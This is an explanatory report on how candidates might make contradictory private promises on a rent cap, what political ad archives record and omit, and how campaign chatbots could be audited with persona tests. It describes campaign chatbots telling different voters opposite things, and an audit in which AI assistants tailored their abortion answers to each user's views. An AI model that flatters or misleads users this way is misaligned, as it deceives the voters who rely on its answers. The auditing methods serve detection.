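Partisanship affects these judgments too. Bonilla (2024) describes two experiments in *The Influence of Partisanship on Assessments of Promise Fulfillment and Accountability*. In the first, Americans read about an official who had promised either to fund a wall on the Mexican border or to fight it, and who then kept the promise, kept part of it or broke it. People from the official's party approved less of the official if the promise was broken, while people from the other party disapproved about equally whatever the official did.

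The other party's voters had noticed the difference between officials who kept the promise and those who broke it. They gave promise-breakers lower scores when Bonilla asked whether the official had been successful and had acted to keep the promise, but this didn't affect whether they liked the official or would vote for a similar one. In the second experiment, the 2,303 respondents also approved more of a promise-breaker from their own party than of a promise-keeper from the other party.

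This may reflect policy preferences rather than blind loyalty. A Democrat who opposes the wall has no reason to reward a Republican for building it. Bonilla's second experiment therefore included human trafficking, which both parties want to stop. On that issue, people approved less of officials who broke their promises, regardless of the officials' party and even when no party was named. Voters seem more willing to punish a broken promise when they wanted the politician to keep it.

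On immigration, independents responded like members of the opposing party, so a broken promise made little difference to their approval. This is a concern because independents often decide close elections.

Some evidence also suggests that partisans can be even-handed. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment conducted between Donald Trump's election in 2016 and his inauguration. Republicans and Democrats punished him equally for threatening another country and then backing down. This finding may not apply to a promise such as a rent cap, which has winners and losers, because foreign threats affect the whole country's reputation.

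### The safer option of being vague

Hadley could avoid making opposite promises by telling everyone that she will be "fair to renters and owners", and this may lose her few votes. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between candidates who stated their positions more or less precisely. On average, vagueness did not put voters off and may have attracted them. People tended to assume that a vague candidate from their own party agreed with them, without being pessimistic about where a vague candidate from the other party stood. When the candidates had no party, vagueness appealed to people who didn't mind risk or were unsure what policy they wanted.

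Other research has looked at parties that try to appeal to voters with different ideologies, a strategy Zeynep Somer-Topcu (2015) calls a "broad appeal". *Too Important to Ignore?* (2022) cites that work among studies suggesting that ambiguity can unite a divided electorate and win votes. In Schneider and Thomson's experiment, vagueness didn't hurt Clark when he voted as respondents wanted, and it left him half a point better off when he didn't.

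The evidence is mixed. A London School of Economics blog article reports that voters in US House elections felt more negatively about candidates whose positions were ambiguous. That finding is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way. Tomz and Van Houweling point out that people pay more attention to candidates they already like and so know more about those candidates' positions.

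Vagueness works less well on issues that voters care about. *Too Important to Ignore?* measured how much 1,869 Dutch adults cared about six policies, including raising the minimum wage and banning factory farming. Each person had a fixed budget of credits to spend on votes for or against the policies, and each extra vote on the same policy took more credits than the last, which made it hard to claim to care strongly about everything. Respondents then chose between fictional candidates from real parties. The more a person cared about an issue, the more heavily they penalised a candidate for being vague about it, and the more likely they were to suspect that the candidate disagreed with them.

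The paper assumes that politicians "cannot be vague to one voter and clear to another", because they take their positions in public. A chatbot removes that constraint, since it could give a vague answer to someone who barely cares about rents and a firm "no cap" to a landlord who asks about it three times. The firm promise is also the better offer for that landlord, if he believes it, because, as Tomz and Van Houweling explain, a voter who can choose a candidate with exactly his own position gains nothing by gambling on a vague one. A candidate is therefore most tempted to contradict herself with the voters who care most, who are also the most likely to remember what she said.

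### Which voters would desert her

One version of Schneider and Thomson's experiment resembles an exposed contradiction. Clark said both that he would "oppose unfair tax breaks" and that he would "support corporate tax incentives". When he then voted as respondents wished, they rated him 6.33, compared with 6.74 if he had been vague. When he voted against their wishes, his ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of statement.

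A drop of 0.4 points out of 10 is small, but Clark had said both things openly and could use the word "unfair" to reconcile them. Hadley secretly told each group the opposite of what she told the other, which is much stronger evidence of dishonesty. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how much exposure would hurt her.

Timing affects who is angry. If the contradiction comes out after she has introduced the cap, renters have what they wanted and mainly the landlords feel cheated. If it comes out before the election, neither group knows which promise she will keep, so both have reason to doubt her. Her firmest supporters will probably still prefer her to her rival, and her rival's supporters were not going to vote for her anyway. The voters she could lose are those who only narrowly favoured her, particularly if they chose her because of what she said about rents.

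Exposure before the vote is a serious threat to a candidate in a close race, even if most voters disregard it. In the earlier example, 24 of Hadley's 54 points come from property owners who believe there will be no cap. If one in six of these owners switches to her rival, the race is tied. If angry owners stay at home instead, one in three would have to do so to tie it. The threat is much weaker for a candidate who is far ahead. If Hadley led 60–40 with the same number of owners behind her, about two in five would have to switch to tie the race.

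## What political advertising archives record and omit

A private promise leaks only if a recipient shows it to someone else, unless it was made in a paid online ad. Facebook, Google and Twitter each opened an archive of US political ads in 2018, so a rival or a reporter can now read many ads without finding anyone who saw them. If Hadley buys one ad that promises a rent cap and another that rules one out, they could find both in an archive and expose the contradiction before the vote. The archives would not include her texts or chatbot conversations.

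### How an ad gets into an archive

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relies first on advertisers to identify themselves. Its policy *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires anyone running such ads in the United States to get authorization and add a "Paid for by" line to each ad. The policy covers ads by, for or about candidates for any public office, including mayor. If Hadley leaves the line out, Meta may notice during its review and reject the ad. If the ad is already running, Meta's software or a user's complaint may flag it, and Meta then stops it and adds it to the archive.

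Google's definition is narrower. Its *Political content* defines a US election ad as one that features a federal, state or territorial candidate or officeholder, a political party at one of those levels, or a state or territorial ballot measure. This leaves out mayors, so in most states Google would treat an ad that features only Hadley like any commercial ad. In Idaho, Maryland, Nevada, New Jersey and Washington, it refuses ads about local candidates.

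Google's political archive also depends on advertisers following the rules. Google said in *Updates to Political Content policy (May 2022)* (2022) that it would include only election ads from advertisers it had verified. Ads from a group that avoided verification would be missing from the political archive, although they might still appear in Google's archive of ordinary ads.

The classification also determines how long an ad stays in the archive. According to Meta's *Ad Library Tools*, the company keeps political ads for seven years, but the public can see most other US ads only while they are running. Google keeps election ads for up to seven years and other ads for one year after it last showed them (Pai, 2026, *Google Ads Transparency Center*). If Hadley wins and runs again four years later, voters could still check her Facebook ads, but her Google ads would have disappeared about three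 years earlier.

### What each entry contains

Three guides to the data describe most of what the public can see: Meta's *Archived Ad*, Pai's guide, and Ayodele and Weiss's introduction to Google's political ads, *How to get started with the Political Ads Transparency Report dataset* (2023).

| | Meta: US political ad | Google: US election ad | Google: ad for a US mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and pictures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
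| Dates | Start and end | Length of run | Last day shown |
| Spending | A range | A range | No |
| Times shown | A range | A range | No |
| Audience the advertiser chose | Only a summary for each advertiser | Age, gender, location | No |
| Ways to search | Words, page or funder | Advertiser, candidate or location | Advertiser or website |

The spending ranges are wide. Meta's lowest is anything under $100, so 100 ads in it could have cost almost nothing or nearly $10,000 in total.

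Meta also publishes the age, gender and region of the people who saw each political ad. In the United States the region is a state, so the archive lists the same location for two ads shown in different parts of Hadley's city. Entries don't show whether viewers rent or own their homes.

The audience that saw an ad can differ from the one the advertiser chose. Meta publishes the ages, genders and locations that advertisers selected for each ad in Britain and the EU, but for US ads the public gets only a summary of each advertiser's choices. Fabio Votta, who studies microtargeting at the University of Amsterdam, notes that these summaries cover only the last 7, 30 or 90 days and arrive a few days late, so anyone who wants a longer record has to keep downloading them.

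Approved researchers can see more in a separate dataset, which, according to Meta's *Table schema*, lists the interests, job titles, schools and postcodes that the advertiser selected for each political ad. Facebook at first left out these details. Social Science One, which arranged academics' access to Facebook data, explained that advertisers guard their targeting because their competitors want to see it.

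Google records less about targeting, but it also permits less of it. Election advertisers can choose their audience only by age, gender, location and the content around the ad, such as the topic of a video. *Google’s « election ads » Policy and Ad Library are a failure of transparency*, by Who Targets Me, the group behind the browser extension used in Germany, calls the archive's data "an inconsistent mess". But it says the targeting limits make Google's political ads easier to interpret than Meta's.

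### Looking up the rent cap

Suppose Hadley uploads a list of renters to Facebook and shows them an ad that reads "I will cap rents", then uploads a list of landlords and shows them one that reads "I will not cap rents". A reporter who suspects her could look up every political ad on her page, or search the whole archive for "cap rents". Meta's *Ad Library API* says the search covers words in an ad's text, images and video audio. To look for promises meant for a few people, the reporter could also list only ads with an estimated audience of at most 1,000.

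The two entries would be strong evidence. Because they come from the platform, Hadley could not dismiss them as faked screenshots. Their dates would show whether both ads ran in the same week, and if they did, she could not plausibly say that she had changed her mind between them. Small audiences make a leak unlikely, but an archive that worked properly would contain both ads however few people saw them.

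Someone still has to compare the ads. If one ad reads "Your rent will not rise by more than 3%" and another reads "Owners will set their own rents", a search for "cap" finds neither. A reporter can avoid this problem by reading all of one candidate's ads, but a large party's ads are harder to gather. In the three months before the 2024 European election, Germany's Christian Democrats advertised from 593 pages, according to Reset Tech's *Elections Monitoring 2024* (2024).

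An archive is less useful for proving selective disclosure. Suppose the landlords' ad promises faster building permits instead, and only renters see the ad about the cap. The public entries might show that most people who saw the permit ad were over 55 and most who saw the cap ad were under 35. That suggests the candidate addressed different groups, but age is a poor guide to who owns property.

The researchers' dataset would not settle the question either. Meta records only whether an ad used a list of people uploaded by the advertiser. Both of Hadley's ads would be marked "yes", so nobody could tell from the data that one list contained landlords and the other renters, or even that the two lists differed.

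Few people could check in any case, because Meta's *Get access* limits the dataset to researchers at universities and nonprofit research institutions. Neither Hadley's opponent nor a reporter at a commercial newspaper could apply. Meta stopped taking new applications on 19 December 2025.

The data also arrive late. According to Meta's *Overview*, the company updates the dataset on the first of each month with ads up to the 21st of the previous month. On that schedule, the last update before the US midterms of 3 November 2026 covered ads only up to 21 October. Targeting data for the final 13 days, including election day, were not due until December.

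If Hadley had bought the ads from Google, the reporter would find both texts by looking up her campaign, but would see only the last day each ad ran. Hadley could say that the first ad ended before she changed her mind, and the reporter could not check this because the archive would not show when the second began. Pai also reports that an ad takes 48 to 72 hours to appear, so one that first ran on the Sunday before a Tuesday election might not show up until after the polls had closed.

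### When one ad has many versions

An archive entry used to correspond to one fixed text and picture, but it may no longer do so, because tools such as Meta's *Advantage+ Creative* show different users different variations of the same ad. Advertisers can also supply several texts and headlines and let the software combine them. Advertising consultant Jon Loomer counts 25 combinations from one image, five texts and five headlines in *You Are Generating Countless Ad Variations*, or 50 if a video replaces the image in some places.

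Meta's archive includes more than one version of an ad's text, with separate lists for main texts, headlines, captions and descriptions. But it gives spending, views and audience only as totals for the whole ad. If a single ad contained both "Hadley will stop your rent going up" and "Hadley will protect a fair return for owners", a reporter could read both lines but could not tell from the entry whether tenants had mostly seen one and owners the other, or how often either had run.

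The separate lists also do not show which lines appeared together. Suppose one headline is "I will cap rents" and one description is "Owners with fewer than five flats are exempt". A small landlord who sees both will expect an exemption, while his tenant, who sees the headline with a different description, will expect a cap on her flat. The archive could contain every word of the ad without showing that the two received different promises.

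Meta's and Google's documentation does not confirm that their archives store every version of an ad that users saw. Meta says its text lists cover each "unique ad card" but does not specify whether this includes every variation its own software makes. Google's archive shows at most five variations of an ad, according to Pai. If Google built an ad from five headlines and five images, using one of each at a time, at least 20 of the 25 combinations would be missing.

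Changes that an advertiser makes by hand are easier to follow. When Hadley edits an ad, Meta saves the new version under a new number, so if she replaces "no cap" with "cap" in October, a record of the original remains.

Language models make it easy to write dozens of versions of an ad, but an archive entry will not show that a model wrote them. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta barred political advertisers from its own generative AI tools in November 2023. A campaign could still write its ads with another company's model and upload them. Meta requires political advertisers to disclose realistic images, video and sound made with generative AI, and since June 2026 its software has also looked for AI-generated media, but neither measure covers written text.

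Targeting records are also becoming less informative, because advertisers increasingly leave the choice of audience to software. Meta's *Audiences Overview* describes a "broad" approach in which the advertiser sets basic limits, such as location, and the delivery system finds the people. Even detailed choices may not bind the system, because Meta now treats many of an advertiser's selections as suggestions, according to Jon Loomer's *Detailed Targeting Is Mostly a Suggestion (And Other Updates)*. If Hadley aims both of her ads at every adult in the city and the software sorts renters from landlords, the targeting record will be identical for both ads. The sorting will show up only in any difference between the ages and genders of the two ads' viewers.

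### Tests of the archives

Outside researchers have found two kinds of fault: ads that are missing from the archives, and entries with wrong or missing details.

Laura Edelson, Tobias Lauinger and Damon McCoy examined the first year of Facebook's US archive in *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* (2020). They found that more than half the pages with political ads had never named a funder, and that advertisers had spent at least $37 million on ads that named no funder. They also found 16 clusters of pages that appeared to be coordinating without disclosing it and had spent over $4 million in total. Hadley could exploit the same weakness by putting each promise on a different page under a different name.

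*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* by Victor Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) is the largest test of what is missing. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers that had run political ads between mid-2020 and early 2021, and checked how well Facebook had identified the political ads that advertisers failed to declare. Worldwide, the undeclared political ads that Facebook missed outnumbered the ads it flagged by 61%. In the United States, 55% of the ads it flagged were not political. Among pages that clearly belonged to political actors, the rate of missed ads was up to 53 times higher in some countries than in the United States.

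Those error rates cover only undeclared ads. Advertisers had declared most of their political ads themselves, so the archive was far more complete than the rates suggest. But Le Pochat and colleagues could look only at advertisers with at least one ad in the political archive, so they could not count advertisers that had stayed out of it entirely. The archive relies mainly on campaigns to declare their ads honestly, and a candidate who wants to hide two opposite promises has a reason not to declare one of them.

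Mozilla and the Finnish company CheckFirst tested 11 companies' ad archives in *Full Disclosure* (2024), after EU law had made such archives compulsory for the largest platforms. They concluded that none gave researchers all the tools and data needed to monitor that year's European election.

Meta's *Updates and differences in the datasets* describes two errors in the targeting data the company released on the three months before the 2020 US election. For fewer than 12% of ads, the data wrongly showed that the advertiser had used or excluded a "custom audience", such as an uploaded list. For fewer than 15%, the data could wrongly show no such audience because the advertiser had later deleted it. The second error would have let a campaign erase the evidence of its targeting after the vote. Meta has preserved this information since November 2021.

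New faults have appeared since then. During Germany's 2025 election campaign, Who Targets Me's *Demographics* warned that Meta's data showed no age targeting even though parties were using it. Anyone relying on the data would have concluded that the parties were addressing voters of all ages.

### The NYU Ad Observatory

Researchers can find out what an archive omits only by comparing it with another record. In 2020 Edelson, McCoy and colleagues at New York University started the Ad Observatory, which collected ads from volunteers through a browser extension called Ad Observer. The extension also supplied the data for The Markup's comparison of ads shown to liberals and conservatives. It recorded targeting information that the public archive lacked, and could reveal political ads that Facebook had failed to label.

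In October 2020, weeks before the presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to shut the extension down and delete the data they had collected. They refused, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its archive tools. The company said the extension broke its rules against automated collection, gathered data about people who had not consented, and put Facebook at risk of breaching a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission.

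The privacy argument had some basis, since extensions can record what a volunteer's friends post. But the researchers said that Ad Observer collected only ads, and that the other people whose data it collected were advertisers, whose names Facebook displays publicly. The Federal Trade Commission rejected the legal argument within days. Samuel Levine, then acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Facebook that the order did not stop it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

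Facebook did not have to restore the accounts, however. A company that keeps an archive voluntarily can also decide who may test it.

### The European Union

Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish a searchable archive of every ad they show, political or not. Each ad must stay in the archive until one year after it last appeared. Its entry must give the ad's content, the person or company behind it, who paid for it if that was someone else, the dates it ran, the number of people reached, and the main criteria for including or excluding particular groups.

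Covering all ads solves part of the problem that Le Pochat and colleagues found, because a political ad gets an entry even if nobody has labelled it political. The law also makes more dates available. In September 2026, Pai looked up 55 image ads from five large commercial advertisers. With Germany selected as the region, 52 had a first-shown date, which Google does not publish for ordinary ads in the United States. But one year is too short to compare a mayor's ads with what she does in a four-year term, and Article 39 does not specify whether a platform must store every automatically generated version of an ad.

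Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, requires each political ad to carry a label and a notice that gives the sponsor, the amount paid, the election concerned and any targeting used. Publishers must keep these notices for seven years. Campaigns may use personal data to target online ads only if people gave them the data and explicitly agreed to that use. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions. It also provides for a single European repository that would combine online political ads from large platforms and smaller publishers.

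Meta and Google responded by leaving the EU political ad market. In a guide for advertisers, Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" and said it would stop accepting political ads there in October 2025. Google stopped in September 2025. According to its *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025), Google also closed its report on EU political ads, though old ads remain in its general archive until their retention period ends. Both companies make an exception for official information about voting.

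The planned repository will not include Meta and Google, the two companies whose archives researchers had used most. Their withdrawal also removed the ads themselves, so a German party can no longer openly buy Facebook ads with opposite messages for travellers and environmentalists. Parties can still publish ordinary posts, according to Meta's guide. A political ad disguised as something else will appear only in the archive of ordinary ads, which keeps entries for one year.

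The European Commission has begun to enforce Article 39 of the Digital Services Act. On 5 December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned its ad archive. The archive left out important information, including an ad's content, its topic and who had paid for it, and the company made people wait too long for results. Without the ads' content, a reporter could not have used the archive to compare two promises.

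In May 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's ad archive did not give enough information about ads' content, their audiences or who paid for them. TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments, which the Commission accepted in December. It agreed to publish ads in full, as users see them, along with their links and the targeting criteria advertisers chose, and to update the archive within 24 hours. TikTok doesn't accept political ads, so its archive is mainly useful for finding those that get past its ban.

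### The United States

No federal law requires online platforms to archive political ads. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain introduced the Honest Ads Act in 2017, which would have required platforms with at least 50 million monthly US visitors to keep a public archive of ads from buyers who spent more than $500 a year on political ads. The archive would have included a copy of each ad, a description of its target audience, the number of views, the dates and the price. Congress has not passed the bill, so Meta and Google can change most of what their US archives contain at any time.

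Television has had such a rule for much longer, but it requires different records. Stations must keep a public file of requests to buy political airtime, including the buyer, the price and when the ads ran. The file need not include the ad itself. That omission matters less than it would online, because everyone watching the channel sees the same ad and a rival can record it.

Several states have passed their own laws on political ad archives. California requires platforms to keep copies of certain campaign ads, with information about their cost and reach, for four years. New York's election board keeps an archive of online ads from groups that spend independently of candidates. Maryland's 2018 law also covered newspapers' websites, and newspapers challenged it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that applying it to them probably violated the First Amendment, because the law forced them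 to publish information and open their records to the state.

Washington's law, among the strictest, requires anyone who sells political advertising there to let the public inspect records of who bought each ad, what it cost and whom it reached. Google and Meta both stopped accepting ads about state and local elections in Washington, but some continued to run on Facebook, and in 2022 a judge fined Meta about $24.7 million for failing to provide the records. As in the EU, detailed disclosure rules led the two largest sellers to give up a market that brought them little money, and candidates in Washington lost a cheap way to reach voters.

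### Britain and Canada

Britain does not require platforms to archive political ads, though Meta and Google include British ones in their archives voluntarily. The Elections Act 2022 requires digital campaign material to name its promoter, which helps a voter who has the ad but not a reporter who has never seen it.

Since 2019, Canada has required large platforms that sell election ads to publish a registry of them. The registry must include a copy of each ad and the name of the person who authorised it, and it must stay public until two years after the vote. Readers could use it to find opposite promises in a campaign's ads, but not to learn who saw them. Google refuses federal political ads during Canadian election periods, so it has none from those periods to list.

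### Messages that no archive covers

All these archives cover paid advertising. When Hadley posts on her own Facebook page without paying, the post does not appear in the ad archive. Anyone can read it while it is up, but if she deletes it, the public has to rely on copies that other people made. A post in a private group is harder to find even while it is up.

The Meta and Google ad archives omit campaign texts, emails, phone calls and conversations with a chatbot on a candidate's own website, because none of these go through an advertising platform's sales system. A campaign may have to report what it paid a texting company, but that report would not show what the campaign promised in the texts.

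Some conversations with a campaign's chatbot begin with an ad, and Meta's archive includes ads on Messenger and WhatsApp. If Hadley paid for one that said "Own property? Ask me about rents", a reporter could look up its text, its spending range and the ages of the people who saw it. But if a landlord tapped the ad and her chatbot told him there would be no rent cap, the archive entry would not include that answer.

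## How private texts and chatbot conversations could be audited

Ad archives leave out campaign texts and chatbot conversations, but auditors could work from messages that voters pass on, from the campaign's logs, or from test conversations of their own. A landlord who has asked Hadley's chatbot about the rent cap has its answer on his phone, and the campaign or its vendor probably has a copy. Anyone who can use the chatbot can also ask it the same question and save the answer.

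### Messages that voters pass on

Emails are the easiest messages to collect because campaigns send them to anyone who subscribes. Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023) gathered more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations during the 2020 US election cycle for *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, and they offer the whole collection to journalists and academics. They studied manipulation rather than contradictory promises, but they also found senders sharing subscribers' addresses in breach of their own privacy policies. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022) lists a separate dataset of emails from the presidential campaigns. An auditor could look for contradictions by joining Hadley's mailing list twice, once as a renter and once as a landlord.

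Campaigns choose who receives their texts, but companies that block spam can still observe texts on a large scale. RoboKiller, a spam-blocking app, estimated that Wisconsin residents received 46 million political texts in 30 days before the 2020 election, 64% of them from Republicans, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State Voters Slammed with Mostly Republican Political Texts*. But a chatbot answers policy questions later in the conversation, so a collection of opening texts would contain few promises.

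Voters sometimes hand over messages that alarm them. In 2024 a Wisconsin resident gave reporters a screenshot of an anonymous text that threatened people with prison for voting illegally, and voting rights groups asked state and federal officials to investigate, as Wisconsin Public Radio's *Voting rights groups request investigation into 'intimidating' texts* reports. A landlord who gets a text promising no cap on rent has no such reason to complain. Auditors would do better to recruit voters in advance and ask them to forward every political message they get.

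Such a panel would have to be very large if its members replied only as often as the voters texted in Wisconsin. At that 0.9% rate, auditors would need about 33,000 members who received the texts to collect 300 conversations. A few hundred could be enough if auditors asked members to reply and gave them questions to put to the chatbot.

### What campaigns and vendors hold

Some campaign vendors and politicians already study these conversations. Convos tells its clients which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often, according to Deseret News. In Britain, the Labour MP Mark Sewards launched an AI version of himself in August 2025 that constituents can talk to at any hour, as Min (2025) reports in *A British politician turned himself into an AI chatbot*. The software sends a recording of each conversation to his office, and PoliticsHome understood that Sewards was going through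 the responses himself.

Complete logs would be the best evidence of what a chatbot told voters. An auditor could draw a random sample of conversations from them, which donated messages and test conversations don't provide, and compare the chatbot's answers with the material the campaign gave the vendor. But unless the law requires otherwise, the campaign decides who sees the logs and how long it keeps them, and Hadley would be unlikely to volunteer conversations that showed her promising opposite things.

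### Tests by reporters and researchers

Outsiders have already tested several political chatbots by asking them questions. In March 2024, WIRED tested one from Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign and found that it relayed material linked to conspiracy theories he had promoted. WIRED also established that the chatbot used OpenAI's models through Microsoft and another company, an arrangement that got around OpenAI's ban on campaign use. The chatbot went offline for about a day and then came back.

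The law lecturer Craig Smith tested "AI Steve", an avatar of the candidate Steve Endacott. He described the test in *Britain's first AI politician claims he will bring trust back to politics* (2024), published two days before Britain's 2024 general election. Endacott's company, Neural Voice, later built the Sewards avatar. PoliticsHome asked that avatar about Gaza, the winter fuel allowance and Labour's pledge to nationalise the railways. Raconteur accused it of a "predisposition for fibbing", citing a Metro reporter's conversation with it.

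These tests show that outsiders can question a politician's chatbot and publish what it says. A reporter can catch a false or embarrassing answer in one conversation, but to find contradictory promises, someone has to ask the same question while posing as different people.

### A persona audit, step by step

Grose and colleagues did this with US senators when they sent each one two letters, for and against immigration reform. An audit of Hadley's chatbot could work the same way:

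1. The auditor writes a fixed set of questions, such as "Will Hadley cap rents?" and "Would the cap cover someone who lets out one flat?" Each should have at least two wordings because, as Dormuth and colleagues found with Wahl.Chat, a chatbot may change its answer when the wording changes.
2. She writes two personas, a tenant and a landlord, whose messages match in everything except what they reveal about themselves. Each conversation starts afresh, preferably from a new phone number, so that the chatbot cannot draw on an earlier one.
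3. A language model reads each reply and extracts any commitments. If the chatbot declined to answer or was too vague to test, the model records that as well.
4. Software compares the commitments in pairs and flags those that Hadley could not keep together.
5. People read both full conversations before they accuse anyone.

The third step matters because similar-sounding replies can commit Hadley to different things.

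| Persona | Chatbot's reply | Commitment recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | "Yes, the cap would cover your flat." | The cap covers owners of one flat |
| Landlord | "Carol knows small owners aren't the problem." | None |
| Landlord | "Owners of one flat would be exempt." | The cap excludes owners of one flat |

Only the first and third replies contradict each other.

The auditor should also save a dated copy of Hadley's website on each day of testing. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that text collected from campaign websites does not show exactly when the campaign posted or changed it. Without dated copies, Hadley could say that the chatbot correctly reported her position at the time.

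A campaign may also tailor its answers to what it already knows about a phone number, regardless of what the person says. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a user's profile details from the effect of the user's behavior. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from election day in 2024, with a language model deciding which posts each account liked or ignored. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, but some gave X a different age, gender or location. Averaged over all 14 personas, these details made almost no difference to what X showed the accounts. They sometimes made a difference for individual personas, but those effects ran in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. Hadley's auditor could likewise have a "tenant" write from a number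 the campaign has listed as a landlord's.

### An audit of six AI assistants

Timoneda (2026) carried out most of these steps in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, but with general-purpose assistants instead of campaign chatbots. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems on five topics. In most conversations, the user revealed a political identity over seven messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The scripts differed only in the user's views. Two language models scored every answer, and a person checked 700 of their classifications.

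GPT-5.5's answers on abortion averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Google's Gemma took no position in any of its 900 answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. On climate change and Nazism, most of the systems gave every user the same firm answer.

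Timoneda points out that a system that agreed with everybody could have the same average score as one that always gave a balanced answer. No single user can notice the difference, because it shows up only when conversations are compared. Likewise, if Hadley's chatbot promised a cap to half the city and no cap to the other half, its average answer would look neutral.

These results don't show how often campaign chatbots contradict themselves, because the assistants had no candidate's programme to follow.

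### How many conversations an audit needs

Suppose 1% of the chatbot's conversations with landlords contain a commitment that conflicts with what Hadley has promised elsewhere. The chance of finding at least one such conversation in a sample of n independent conversations is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% when n is 299.

| Share of conversations with a deviant commitment | Conversations for an 80% chance of finding one | Conversations for a 95% chance |
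|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 322 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 |

The number of messages an auditor needs to sample hardly depends on the size of the campaign. In the 2024 race for governor of Tokyo, the candidate Takahiro Anno's avatar answered 8,600 questions from voters, according to *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025). If 1% of the answers had been deviant, a random sample of about 300 would very probably have included at least one, even if there had been 8 million answers.

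But the 300 conversations have to be of the kind in which the problem occurs. If an auditor divides them equally among ten personas and only one persona receives deviant promises, only 30 conversations could reveal the problem, and she has a 26% chance of finding it. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and identity. That was enough to measure large shifts, but it would leave about a 60% chance of missing a problem that occurs in 1% of conversations.

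If an auditor checks 300 conversations and finds no problems, they can be 95% confident that the problem rate is below about 1%. In a campaign with 10,000 conversations, nearly 100 voters could still have heard something different.

The conversations needed for an audit would cost little. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, running the model cost about 5 cents per political conversation. At that price, an auditor could have an AI hold 300 conversations as a tenant and 300 as a landlord for about $30.

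### The false-alarm problem

Comparing messages with each other creates another problem, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of messages. A thousand messages make 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs. If software wrongly reports a contradiction in 0.1% of them, it produces about 500 false alarms. At two minutes each, a person would need nearly 17 hours to check them and might find only one real contradiction among the reports.

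Published error rates are usually much higher than 0.1%. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) used a language model to find parliamentary speeches about AI and work. The model agreed with a human coder on 97.8% of 538 speeches, and on 85.8% of 190 speeches chosen to be difficult. Recognising a topic is a different task from detecting a contradiction, but the 2.2% disagreement in the first comparison can serve as an illustrative error rate.

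| What the auditor compares | Comparisons | False alarms at 0.1% | False alarms at 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message with every other | 499,500 | about 500 | about 11,000 |
| Messages on the same topic (50 topics, 20 messages each) | 9,500 | about 10 | about 210 |
| Each message with the published programme | 1,000 | 1 | 22 |

Comparing every text and chatbot answer with the election programme produces the fewest false alarms, but it misses contradictions on questions the programme doesn't cover, where chatbots are most likely to invent positions.

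A persona audit avoids most of the problem because the auditor chooses the questions. If the auditor collects 300 answers about small landlords with each of two personas, the software only has to sort 600 answers into "covered", "exempt" and "no commitment", rather than judge 90,000 pairs. If it got 2.2% wrong, about 13 answers would be in the wrong group. In an afternoon, people could reread every answer that differs from the usual one.

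### How well models detect contradictions

In *Misleading through Inconsistency*, Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber (2025) tested models on 698 pairs of short political statements, most of them based on German and Swiss voting-advice tools. At least five people labelled each pair as consistent, unrelated or inconsistent in one of three ways. A surface contradiction, where the statements cannot both be true, comes closest to the strict sense of contradictory commitments. The looser kinds include pairs such as "We will provide extensive social benefits" and "We will lower all taxes", which a government could reconcile by borrowing.

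The scores below compare each reader with the majority of the human labels. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Reader | Any inconsistency | Surface contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| One person | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Estimated ceiling, given how often people disagree | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The models were as good as a single person at noticing inconsistencies, but somewhat worse at identifying strict contradictions. Some of those errors probably came from confusing one kind of inconsistency with another. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The low ceiling is the more lasting result because it comes from people disagreeing about whether vague statements conflict, which a better model can't settle.

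Models do well at placing whole documents on a political scale. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's scores for 18 British party manifestos correlated with crowd workers' scores at 0.98 on economic policy and 0.94 on social policy. This result is only partly relevant, because errors on individual sentences tend to average out across the manifestos' 18,263 sentences, while an accusation against Hadley may depend on one sentence. *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (2026), which tested how well models sort manifesto statements into policy categories, warns that automated coding can produce misleading claims about parties and recommends that people check the results.

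### Tracking promises after the vote

Other software checks promises against what politicians later do. *PledgeTracker* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that researchers at Cambridge and Queen Mary University of London built with Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation. The system searches the web for news about a pledge, arranges the events by date and discards those that reveal nothing about progress. Over three months in 2025, two fact-checkers used it to follow 68 pledges from Labour's 2024 manifesto. Of the events it kept, 76% were useful, but it discarded 45% of the useful events it had found.

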